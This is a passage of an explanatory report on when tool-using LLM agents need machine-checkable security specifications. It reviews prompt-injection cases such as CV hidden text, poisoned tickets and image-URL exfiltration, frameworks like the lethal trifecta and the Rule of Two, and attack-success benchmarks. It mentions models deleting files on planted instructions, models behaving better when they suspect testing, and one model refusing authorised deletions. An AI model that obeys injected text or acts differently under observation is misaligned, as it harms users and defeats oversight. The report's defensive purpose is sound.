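# Security specifications for tool-using LLM agents: when outside inputs and hand-offs between agents require them

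## What is a security specification for an agent?

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, where it chooses a tool call, reads the result and continues until the task ends. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a database lookup, a web fetch, an email sender or another agent. Some of these calls spend money or send information to strangers, and strangers also write some of the text that influences which calls the agent makes. A security specification explicitly states which actions and data flows are forbidden, allowed or required in an agent system, even under attack. For example, an airline's support agent could have a small specification with one rule: "A customer can cancel only their own ticket."

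Developers can also leave such limits to the model's judgment. What they are trusting in that case depends on how an agent runs.

### The agent loop

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use a calendar agent as their example. It resolves scheduling conflicts after each calendar edit, and it has three tools: one lists events, one changes an event, one sends email. The developer guides Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling* give much the same steps for any agent of this kind:

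1. The application sends the model its standing instructions, the user's message and a description of each tool.
2. The model replies with an answer, or with a request that names a tool and fills in its arguments (the email tool, say, with an address and a message).
3. The application's code runs the tool.
4. The application sends the whole exchange back with the result added, and the model chooses again.

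The loop ends when the model makes no further request. The model's context is all the text available to it at a given step.

The model requests tool calls but doesn't run them, so a developer can put code between its request and step 3 to check each call against the specification and stop any that break it. That code is an enforcement point. Developers can't always add one, though. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished before the developer's application receives anything.

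### One stream of text

The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments) that includes instructions, user messages, fetched web pages and tool descriptions. OpenAI inserts the tool descriptions into the system message. Vendors mark the parts of the context with role tags, such as system, user and tool output, and train models to give some roles more authority than others, but the tags are also tokens in the same sequence.

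Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activations reflect the tags on its text. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with an open model, gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text. The probabilities therefore depended almost entirely on the style of the text. Role confusion also predicted the success of attacks, which rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest, across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data.

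Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) present a theorem on the same point in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They consider an ideal detector that must decide from the model's internal representation of some text whether the source was trusted. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the detector's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. TV is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they never overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. Raw word vectors clearly overlap, because "the" has the same vector in an instruction and in a web page. Pant and colleagues assume that deeper representations also overlap but don't derive it, so that half of the argument rests on evidence like the gardening test. The theorem's exemptions are more useful to a developer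 than the limit itself, which does not apply where something outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, such as someone who writes to the airline's agent to trick it into cancelling a stranger's booking. In the indirect form, the text is in content the agent reads, and the user may be an innocent victim, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it. The CV is an untrusted source, meaning any input that someone outside the operator's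 control could have written or altered.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes an injection in the input from a successful attack, since a model may read a planted instruction and still carry on with the user's task. The damage occurs when the model follows the instruction and takes a consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes state, spends money or sends information to someone not already entitled to it.

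Databases had a problem similar to prompt injection when attackers typed commands in SQL, their query language, into form fields. Developers solved it by setting the structure of the query before adding the user's input. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), this works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, and natural language has no such grammar. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, and prefers to treat it as a case of an older problem, the confused deputy.

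A confused deputy is a component tricked into using its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the billing file was also stored. A user who knew the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy attributed the failure to the compiler drawing authority from two sources with no way to keep them apart. The code was correct when written and became incorrect when someone granted the extra permission. Adding a tool to a working agent carries the same risk.

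*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent must take the file's identifier from the search result, so outside text has to have some influence on what the agent does. If the search result also contains an instruction to send a copy to an outside address, the agent is technically able to do that too. The paper therefore lets outside text suggest an action but not authorise one.

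Part of the remedy is least privilege, the principle that a component gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. An agent without an email tool cannot email anybody. But the calendar agent needs both to read events and to send email, so it can leak event details even with only the access it needs. Something must also govern what information passes from the calendar into emails.

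### One requirement at three levels of precision

In Doshi and colleagues' example, an agent leaks private information without any attacker being involved. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which conflicts with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

The instruction "do not leak private data" states a reasonable goal, but nobody can check whether an agent follows it, because it doesn't define which data is private or who must not see it.

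Doshi and colleagues propose a verifiable rule in plain words. In shortened form, it requires an event's details to be kept from everyone who isn't attending, and forbids any email containing details its recipient shouldn't see. Two people with the calendar and the sent mail would mostly agree on whether the agent broke the rule.

For a program, the same rule might become a test that runs before each email is sent and checks `recipient in event.attendees` for every event whose details went into the message. The comparison is trivial, but knowing which events' details went into the message is hard and requires labels that travel with the data. Other rules are much easier to check. For the airline agent, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the check `user == ticket.user` before a cancellation, and the airline's database already holds both values.

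Most published work stops at the first level or before it. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 61% state no requirements, another 24% give only goals whose key word is undefined, and only 9% have verifiable rules. Benchmarks reflect what researchers care about more than what companies deploy, so these figures are weak evidence about industry practice. Still, all five benchmarks with verifiable rules for the agent as a whole concern agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, for which such rules should be easiest to write.

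Making a rule more precise can also change its meaning. One benchmark forbids an agent to offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it, and deciding what counts as asking takes judgment. Hong and colleagues suggest a checkable substitute, which is to block the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule perfectly, but it would refuse many customers who asked in different words.

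### Three senses of "formal"

The Common Criteria (2012), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, uses "informal" for anything written in natural language. Most policies that an office would call formal, because somebody has written them down and approved them, would be informal in this sense.

A specification in the second sense is machine-checkable, meaning a program can decide whether a given action complies with it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system that turns an agent's instructions into rules in Cedar, a language for access policies. A deterministic program evaluates the rules outside the model's context, so an attacker can't persuade it with text. If the program hits an error, it blocks the action.

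The third sense is "mathematically proved." *Tether* (2026) enforces a policy while the agent runs, and separately tries to prove that under this policy the system can never get from its starting state to a state the developer has defined as bad. An LLM writes the proof, and Lean, a proof checker, verifies it. If the proof attempt fails, the LLM looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the bad state. Doshi and colleagues ran a weaker check with Alloy, a modelling tool, which searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. It quickly found leaks when no policy applied and found none once the policy was in place. This is good evidence that the policy prevents leaks within that length, but it doesn't rule them out in longer sequences.

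From here on, "formal specification" has the second sense, a security specification precise enough for a program to decide whether a given action complies. This is looser than the usage in the Common Criteria, which reserves "formal" for restricted languages with a mathematical basis and calls restricted languages without one "semiformal". A line of code that compares two customer numbers would probably be semiformal by that test. (Those are the 2012 definitions; the standard's international edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), is now in its fifth version.)

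The term "formally verified" can also mislead here. Cedar is formally verified as a language, but a policy written in it can still permit the wrong thing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that strong runtime guarantees hold only if the policy is correct. Writing a correct policy is not easy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. That is one benchmark and a planning language, so the figure may not carry over to access rules. But an access rule can certainly fail in the same way, by running without errors while meaning something other than what its writer intended.

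### What a security specification is not

A security specification is most easily confused with a "tool specification". *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) uses that phrase for a tool's interface description, which contains its name, a sentence on what it does and a schema listing its parameters and their types. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes every call fit the schema, but a call that fits can still do serious harm. For example, an email schema requires an address but accepts any address. The two kinds of specification overlap in places. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in arguments that their code already knows. In its example, a refund tool has no order number parameter because the code supplies the number. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also stops the model from refunding someone else's order.

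A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context, may contain the same rule as a specification, word for word, but the prompt alone can't enforce the rule if the model doesn't follow it. On three benchmarks, Hong and colleagues found that agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules were only in the prompt. Checks in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before.

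Trained refusal is a model's habit, learned before deployment, of declining harmful requests. When Pan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of harmful requests, it refused 58% of them as a chatbot, but 3% of the same requests when they added an agent's role description, tool instructions and tool descriptions. The model is small and now old, and the numbers will differ for current models. Even in a better model, trained refusal would miss most of what a specification forbids, because those actions aren't harmful in general. Cancelling a ticket is normal, for example, but whether a particular customer may cancel a particular ticket depends on facts in the airline's database, which earlier training cannot supply.

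### Security and safety

Hong and colleagues define security requirements as constraints on a system's behaviour when an adversary is present, and safety requirements as limits on the harm it does through accident or error. They reasonably decline to sort rules by these definitions, since a rule such as "refunds above $50 require approval" stops a fraudster and an honest mistake equally well, and its wording doesn't show which one its author had in mind. The calendar rule would likewise have prevented the accidental email about the appointment, and it would also block an attacker who planted text in a meeting invitation to get the same details.

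The distinction between accidents and attacks matters more when someone asks how well a limit holds. Accidents happen at some rate, which a developer can measure and perhaps accept. An attacker keeps trying until something works, so the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the failure rate under attack.

In either case, somebody has to write the machine-checkable limits, maintain the information they depend on, and deal with the legitimate actions they block. An agent that reads strangers' email and can send its own is plainly different from one that looks up opening hours in a company's own database. Which deployments need machine-checkable limits?

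## Which combinations of access create the need?

Three published rules come closest to an answer. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, published one in June 2025, Meta published another in October 2025, and Microsoft published the third in May 2026. All three consider which combinations of things an agent can read and do, so a developer can apply them before an attack. Only Microsoft's rule directly addresses when to put machine-checkable limits on tool calls. Willison's and Meta's rules describe when an agent is dangerous, and a specification is one of several possible responses to that danger.

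### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent three capabilities at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, by any route that could bring an attacker's text or images to the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

An agent that can read outside content, access private data and send data out can follow a planted instruction to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. If the agent lacks any one of these three abilities, this kind of theft fails.

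It is easy to overlook one of the three. A tool that loads images is a less obvious form of external communication than one that sends email, but it can also send data out, in an image's web address. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, whose agent could email the user's own inbox without approval. Those emails could load images from outside websites, so a user who opened one could unknowingly send data to an attacker. Untrusted content can be just as hard to spot. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practitioner's guide, describes a company's internal issue tracker that automatically imported support tickets from the public. An attacker's ticket could get an agent to look for access credentials and post them in a public comment.

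Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel that carried the data out. The list is good evidence that attackers can exploit the combination, but it doesn't show how often criminals do. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar notes that the best-known cases are still research demonstrations.

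Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns this advice into a rule that a program can check. In its example company, if an agent has permission both to read the database and to send external email or make web requests, a filter removes the external permission. The rule applies whether or not the agent reads untrusted content, so it will restrict some harmless agents, but nobody has to decide which inputs are trustworthy.

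Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes files because of instructions on a web page may have no private data and no way to send any. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) widens the third capability to cover external actions in general, including changes to databases and writes to persistent memory. Meta had already made a similar change.

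### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the following properties within a session, meaning one run that starts with a fresh context:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

If an agent needs all three, Meta says it should not operate autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must have another reliable way to validate them. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

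Meta's main example is Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches old mail and sends replies. It has all three properties, so instructions in a spam email could make it forward the user's private mail to a stranger. Meta describes three ways to prevent this.

In the [BC] configuration, Email-Bot processes only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. In an annotated copy of Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asks how a developer is supposed to tell spam from private mail in the same inbox. A sender filter would also have to cover stored mail, since strangers wrote some of that too.

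In the [AC] configuration, Email-Bot has no access to sensitive data or systems, for instance because it runs in a test environment. A planted instruction can then do little harm, but the bot can no longer manage a real inbox.

In the [AB] configuration, the bot can send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. A list of trusted recipients would stop the bot from forwarding mail to a stranger. It probably wouldn't stop the bot from sending phishing messages to the user's friends, another attack Meta mentions, because friends are likely to be on the list. A person who reads the draft might catch the phishing message.

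The lists of senders and recipients are already small security specifications. Someone has to maintain them, and code outside the model has to apply them. The [AC] configuration doesn't need a rule for each call, because the agent can't access anything sensitive.

Meta works through three more hypothetical agents:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta limits the other property |
|---|---|---|
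| Travel assistant | [A] web search; [B] the user's private information | [C] A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources returned |
| Web research assistant | [A] web pages; [C] filling in forms and sending requests to any address | [B] The browser runs in isolation without the user's logged-in sessions, and the agent gets limited private information beyond the initial prompt |
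| Internal coder | [B] some production systems; [C] changes to those systems | [A] A filter selects data by who wrote it, and people review what it wrongly blocks |

The travel assistant still has [C], in a narrower form. Such limits can have gaps. For example, Anthropic restricted Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found an exception that also let the tool follow links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker could build a site where the agent's choice of links revealed private details about the user. Anthropic has since removed the exception.

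The internal coder depends on identifying who wrote each piece of data. The researcher who annotated Meta's post expects this to be very difficult for code, because most code changes have no signature proving who made them.

### Changing configuration during a session

An agent may need web access early in a task and private data later. Meta allows a one-way switch between configurations within a session. For example, an agent can start in [AC] to browse the internet, then lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems.

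The switch has to be one-way because everything the agent has read stays in its context. After the switch, that still includes text from strangers' web pages, so the agent has [A] and [B]. If it regained web access, it would have all three properties, and an instruction it read before the switch could still take effect. Meta's example mentions only disabling communication, but [C] also includes changing state, so an agent that could still alter the internal systems would break the rule too.

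Duffield (2026), in *Escaping the Trifecta*, describes a design for an agent that investigates software bugs. The agent searches the web freely in a research phase, but loses web search when it first queries production data. It regains web search only if a person reviews its context and approves a reset. Duffield points out that the original bug ticket may contain private data, which would complete the trifecta during the research phase, so the person who passes the ticket to the agent has to remove that data first.

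Duffield's agent usually finishes by proposing a code change. This satisfies Willison's rule as long as the proposal can't reach an outsider. Under Meta's rule, submitting the proposal may count as changing state, which would give the agent all three properties and mean it needs supervision. Duffield expects people to review such an agent's work anyway, so the difference between the rules may not matter much here, though it would for an agent that applied its own changes.

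### Are two properties safe?

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to calling [A] and [C] together safe, because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state could do harm without access to private data. He added that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, who co-wrote Meta's post, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, including one that holds no private data. An agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter to the user's security. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

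The reply mostly answers the objection, but it makes [B] harder to judge, because the developer has to consider what the agent could harm as well as what it could reveal. For example, an agent that reads the news and posts to a company's public social media account has [B] on Ayzenberg's reading, because a false announcement from that account could do serious damage. But the agent has no private data, so a developer who looked only for that would conclude that it lacked [B].

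Meta itself says that the rule also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, spam, or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer. It adds that a design that follows the rule can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage mirrors, Ayzenberg calls the rule a "minimum bar" for preventing the most severe effects of prompt injection and says it isn't a sufficient level of security.

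### Agents that need all three

A commenter in the same discussion asks whether much of the value of LLMs to the general public depends on all three properties. If so, the rule requires a person in the loop, and that person will approve everything once there is too much to read. McKerchar agrees that people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and act on it. He says pilot projects have failed because the agents were too constrained to be useful.

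An Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers, which Willison reported on in August 2026, supports the worry about approvals. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. Anthropic published the figure in support of its own Claude Code auto mode, which it says would have blocked 89% of those actions. Coding agents also ask for permission unusually often, and people may consider a rare request more carefully, such as one to pay a deposit. McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and requiring human approval for rare, irreversible ones.

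Another response is to divide the work. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of a developer with a software fault to fix:

1. An agent with access to the code writes a research plan.
2. A new session with web access, and without the code, carries out the plan and saves its results.
3. A session with access to the code uses the results to write a fix.

A person reads the plan and the results before the next session uses them. This review is essential because the results contain material from strangers' web pages, and loading them at the start of a session puts that untrusted text into the agent's fresh context.

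Willison prefers to restrict the channels that could carry data out, which he says is usually the easiest change to make without losing much usefulness. OpenAI did this in ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound network requests. But OpenAI says planted text can still affect ChatGPT's behaviour and the accuracy of its answers. Meta concedes that some agents are still hard to fit into its rule, such as those that run in the background, because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

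These responses narrow the agent's access without removing any of the three properties completely. Someone therefore has to decide which recipients the agent may write to, which web addresses it may open and when its permissions change. Those decisions are a security specification, and the need for one is clearest when an agent must have all three properties.

### Microsoft's criteria

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, an optional part of its Agent Framework that labels data by trustworthiness and sensitivity and checks the labels before a tool runs. Microsoft recommends it when:

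- the agent takes in content from sources the developer doesn't fully control, such as email, scraped web pages or other companies' services
- the agent has privileged tools, such as sending email, writing to production systems or spending money, that untrusted content should not be able to reach
- the agent handles data of mixed sensitivity and needs a firm rule about which private values can't leave through which public channels
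- the developer needs an audit trail for compliance

Microsoft considers plain tool-calling enough when:

- one trusted source supplies everything the agent reads, and everything it produces goes to one trusted destination
- the agent has no privileged tools, so that the worst case is a wrong answer and not a wrong action
- the developer is building a prototype and labelling data would slow the work down

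Microsoft calls this a rough guide and doesn't say whether one item is enough. An agent that only summarises web pages fits both lists, because it reads outside content (the first item of the upper list) and has no privileged tools (the second item of the lower list). The most sensible reading is that an agent needs the checks when it has both outside content and privileged tools. Mixed sensitivity and audit requirements are each sufficient reasons by themselves, and neither depends on an attacker.

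The exemption for prototypes exists for convenience. A prototype connected to a real mailbox is as exposed as a finished product, so it is safer to apply the exemption only to prototypes that use test data.

Microsoft's documentation for FIDES gives nearly the same lists but adds tools that read secrets to the examples of privileged tools. An agent that can only read may therefore still need the checks. According to the documentation, general precautions, such as validating each function's inputs, apply in every case.

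### The path from an untrusted source

The three rules all test whether an untrusted source can influence a consequential action or a disclosure. Several other works state this test more directly. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), an injection that does real harm must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability that the agent was not supposed to have.

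To apply the test, a developer lists the inputs an outsider could write or alter, then the actions and channels that could do damage. For each pair, the developer checks if the input could affect whether the action happens or what it contains. If it could, the developer can remove the access or write a rule for the action.

Text can influence an agent without giving it an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls one form of this judgment manipulation, in which an agent correctly treats text as data but the data misleads it. For example, a shopping agent that reads fake reviews may buy the wrong product even though none of the reviews contains an instruction. Scanning the text for commands would miss this. OpenAI reports that even attacks with explicit requests increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filters usually miss the fully developed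 ones. In its example, an email disguised as a routine staffing follow-up asked ChatGPT to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked in 50% of tests.

Outside input can also influence only part of what an agent does. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. The assistant fixes its plan and the recipient before it reads the calendar, so planted text in a calendar entry can't add an action or redirect the email, but it can still change what the email says. The developer then has to decide whether to limit the email's contents too or accept the remaining risk.

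Untrusted input may reach an agent through stored data. In the Hacker News discussion, one participant asks whether a company can trust its own customer database. Willison replies that anything an attacker might be able to fill in is untrusted, including web form entries. The participant points out that any customer database that has stored an email would then be untrusted. An agent's memory raises the same problem across sessions because, as McKerchar notes, a poisoned entry loads every time the agent starts. Meta's rule counts properties within one session, so a developer who uses it also has to treat memory as a possible untrusted input.

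Under such a strict test, most useful agents will have at least one path. Even the agent that emails Alice the quarterly report has one, through the search result. A path shows where the developer has to specify which influence is acceptable, but it isn't necessarily a flaw.

### Different verdicts on the same agent

Microsoft's own example is an agent that sorts issues, the bug reports and requests that people file on a software project. It reads issues from the public and files from the project, some of which may contain secrets, and it can post comments and edit files. All the rules identify it as dangerous. They differ on agents with less access:

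| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Microsoft's criteria | Path from an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-sorting agent with all its tools | Present | Needs supervision | Use the checks | Yes, to a disclosure or an edit |
| The same agent on a public project with no secrets, able only to read issues and edit code | Absent | Needs supervision | Use the checks | Yes, to an edit |
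| Meta's web research assistant | Absent | Allowed | Use the checks if submitting forms is privileged | Yes, to a form submission |
| CV-scoring model with no other tools | Absent | Allowed | Plain tool-calling | No, unless software acts on the score |
| Calendar agent whose entries all come from the user | Absent | Allowed | Use the checks | No |

The issue-sorting agent on a public project has no private data to steal, so it doesn't meet the trifecta. A stranger could still try to get it to insert a security hole into code that other people will run. Meta's diagram lists source code under [B], so this agent has all of Meta's three properties.

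Whether the research assistant needs a security specification depends on whose losses count. A malicious page could make it submit forms on other websites, perhaps to post spam. The user would lose little, because the browser has no access to the user's accounts. Meta explicitly excludes spam from its rule, but the owners of those websites might reasonably want a limit on what the assistant can submit.

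The CV-scoring model produces only a number, and a recruiter decides what to do with it. If the employer's software instead automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, the number triggers an action that candidates can influence through what they write. The model and its access are the same in both cases, so a developer has to check what happens to the output as well as which tools the model has.

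The calendar agent comes from Doshi and colleagues' example, in which it disclosed a medical appointment without any attack. It lacks the trifecta, satisfies the Rule of Two, and has no path from an untrusted source. Only Microsoft's criterion about mixed sensitivity covers it. A developer who finds no such path has ruled out prompt injection, but may still need a specification to prevent accidental disclosures. If other people can send the user invitations, the agent also has a path from an untrusted source.

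## Can a more robust model make a specification unnecessary?

Meta's Rule of Two is a stopgap until models can reliably resist prompt injection. The leading models came much closer to this during 2026. They now resist nearly all the injections in standard tests, and in a few tests every attack fails. If a model hardly ever follows a planted instruction, a developer may doubt the value of maintaining rules that also block some legitimate work. A robust model can also resist unforeseen attacks that a specification doesn't cover.

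### Recent resistance figures

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs a benchmark that uses planted instructions to try to make agents steal data, destroy it or move money. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an attacker with 15 attempts has an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) puts the figure at 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

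The best result comes from web browsing, where Opus 5 stopped every attack in 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem.

The table adds figures for other attacks. The Fable 5 figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed Anthropic's system card for the model. The Gemini figures come from *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, by an independent researcher (Leong, 2026).

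| Model | Type of attack | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan: indirect injection in coding, tool use and screen control | 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection against a browser agent | 129 scenarios | 3.7% without extra safeguards, 0% with them |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive injection against a coding agent | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
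| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan: indirect injection in coding, tool use and screen control | 1,810 attacks | 8.5% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect injection | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated direct injection | Average per query | 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash | Planted instructions in scripted conversations | 50 to 250 responses per scenario | At most 2.5% |

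Small differences between companies' reported scores are not very informative because the attack sets differ. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the Gray Swan attacks that Anthropic used and 27.0% on the larger set that OpenAI used. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and uses it in internal tests, so the 0.21% result may make the model look more robust than it is. Gray Swan's attacks, by contrast, come from outside OpenAI.

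Newer models don't always improve on every measure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recounts OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's refusals. Jailbreaks differ from indirect injections, but developers train models to resist both, and resistance gained in one version can shrink in the next.

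The zero for browsing also depends on auto mode, which scans incoming text for hidden instructions and uses a separate classifier to review risky actions before they run. Without auto mode, 3.7% of the attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. The classifier is a check outside the model, although it does not apply a written rule. A developer who cites this result as a reason to trust the model is therefore also relying on something close to an enforcement point.

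### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark usually replays attacks written earlier, but an attacker with a particular target can see what fails and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tuning their attacks to each defence. They used human testers and three automated methods that repeatedly adjust an attack to make it work better (gradient descent, reinforcement learning and random search). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

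This is strong evidence against judging a defence by a fixed list of attacks, but it doesn't show that adaptive attackers can beat every model. Defenders have done better in later tests. According to Digital Applied, adaptive attacks on coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8.

Leong used an LLM to rewrite attacks that tried to make an agent delete files. Within 50 queries, the LLM found one that always worked against GPT-4.1-mini, even with the strongest protective prompt in the study. Against Claude Sonnet 5, it found nothing in 900 queries. However, the LLM rewriting the attacks on Sonnet 5 was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and old model, and a serious attacker would use a better one.

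Sometimes changing the tone of the planted text is enough to make a model follow it. GPT-5.5 never deleted the files when the text was full of claims of authority and urgency. When Leong replaced this with a calm request that claimed no authority, the model deleted them in 84% of 150 trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four such variations, but deleted the files in 69.3% of trials when the request was one item in a list of routine tasks. The system prompt didn't forbid deletion, so these tests measure how readily a model acts on unverified text, not how often it breaks an explicit rule.

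### How to read a zero

Leong's study is mainly about self-arbitration, which is the model's own resolution of conflicting instructions. In one experiment, 37 models each received a prepared conversation with an instruction to take a privileged action, in four scenarios:

- The instruction is in a record that the agent retrieves from memory.
- The instruction is in a tool's output.
- The instruction is in a task queue, alongside legitimate tasks.
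- The instruction arrives in a memory update after two ordinary turns, and a general request to carry on with scheduled maintenance follows.

Averaged over each company's models, the attacks succeeded 65.1% of the time against OpenAI's, 43.7% against Google's and never against Anthropic's. The Anthropic result covers eight models and 14,613 responses, but the whole experiment had only 44 distinct prompts, which Leong repeated many times, so the result is less conclusive than the number of responses makes it look. It shows that the Claude models respond consistently to these prompts, but not that they would withstand thousands of different attacks.

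Claude Opus 5's zero is especially hard to interpret. In the task-queue scenario without any added defence, a content filter on the platform stopped 238 of its 250 responses, so the result there mostly reflects the filter. The filter stopped another 17 in the tool-output scenario. For the remaining responses, Opus 5 may have recognised that the instruction had no authority, or it may be reluctant to take privileged actions in this set-up. Leong's experiment could not distinguish these explanations because it had no control in which the same model received a legitimate request in the same format.

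Another of Leong's experiments did include legitimate requests. In it, Gemini 3 Flash Preview never carried out a malicious deletion, but in one of the two message formats it also carried out none of the 50 deletions the user had authorised. Its perfect security score in that format therefore doesn't show whether the model can resist attacks.

Measured failure rates also depend on the scoring rule. Leong gave 29 models varied requests to delete files while a stored record contained an instruction to preserve one folder. The average failure rate was 1.21% when counting only deletions that named the folder, 12.9% when counting deletions of a parent folder, which would normally remove the protected one as well, and 20.2% when counting every deletion. The first version of the study, in August 2026, gave only the lowest figure. Leong's October revision gives all three and withdraws several of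 the earlier conclusions.

Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

### What external authorisation changed

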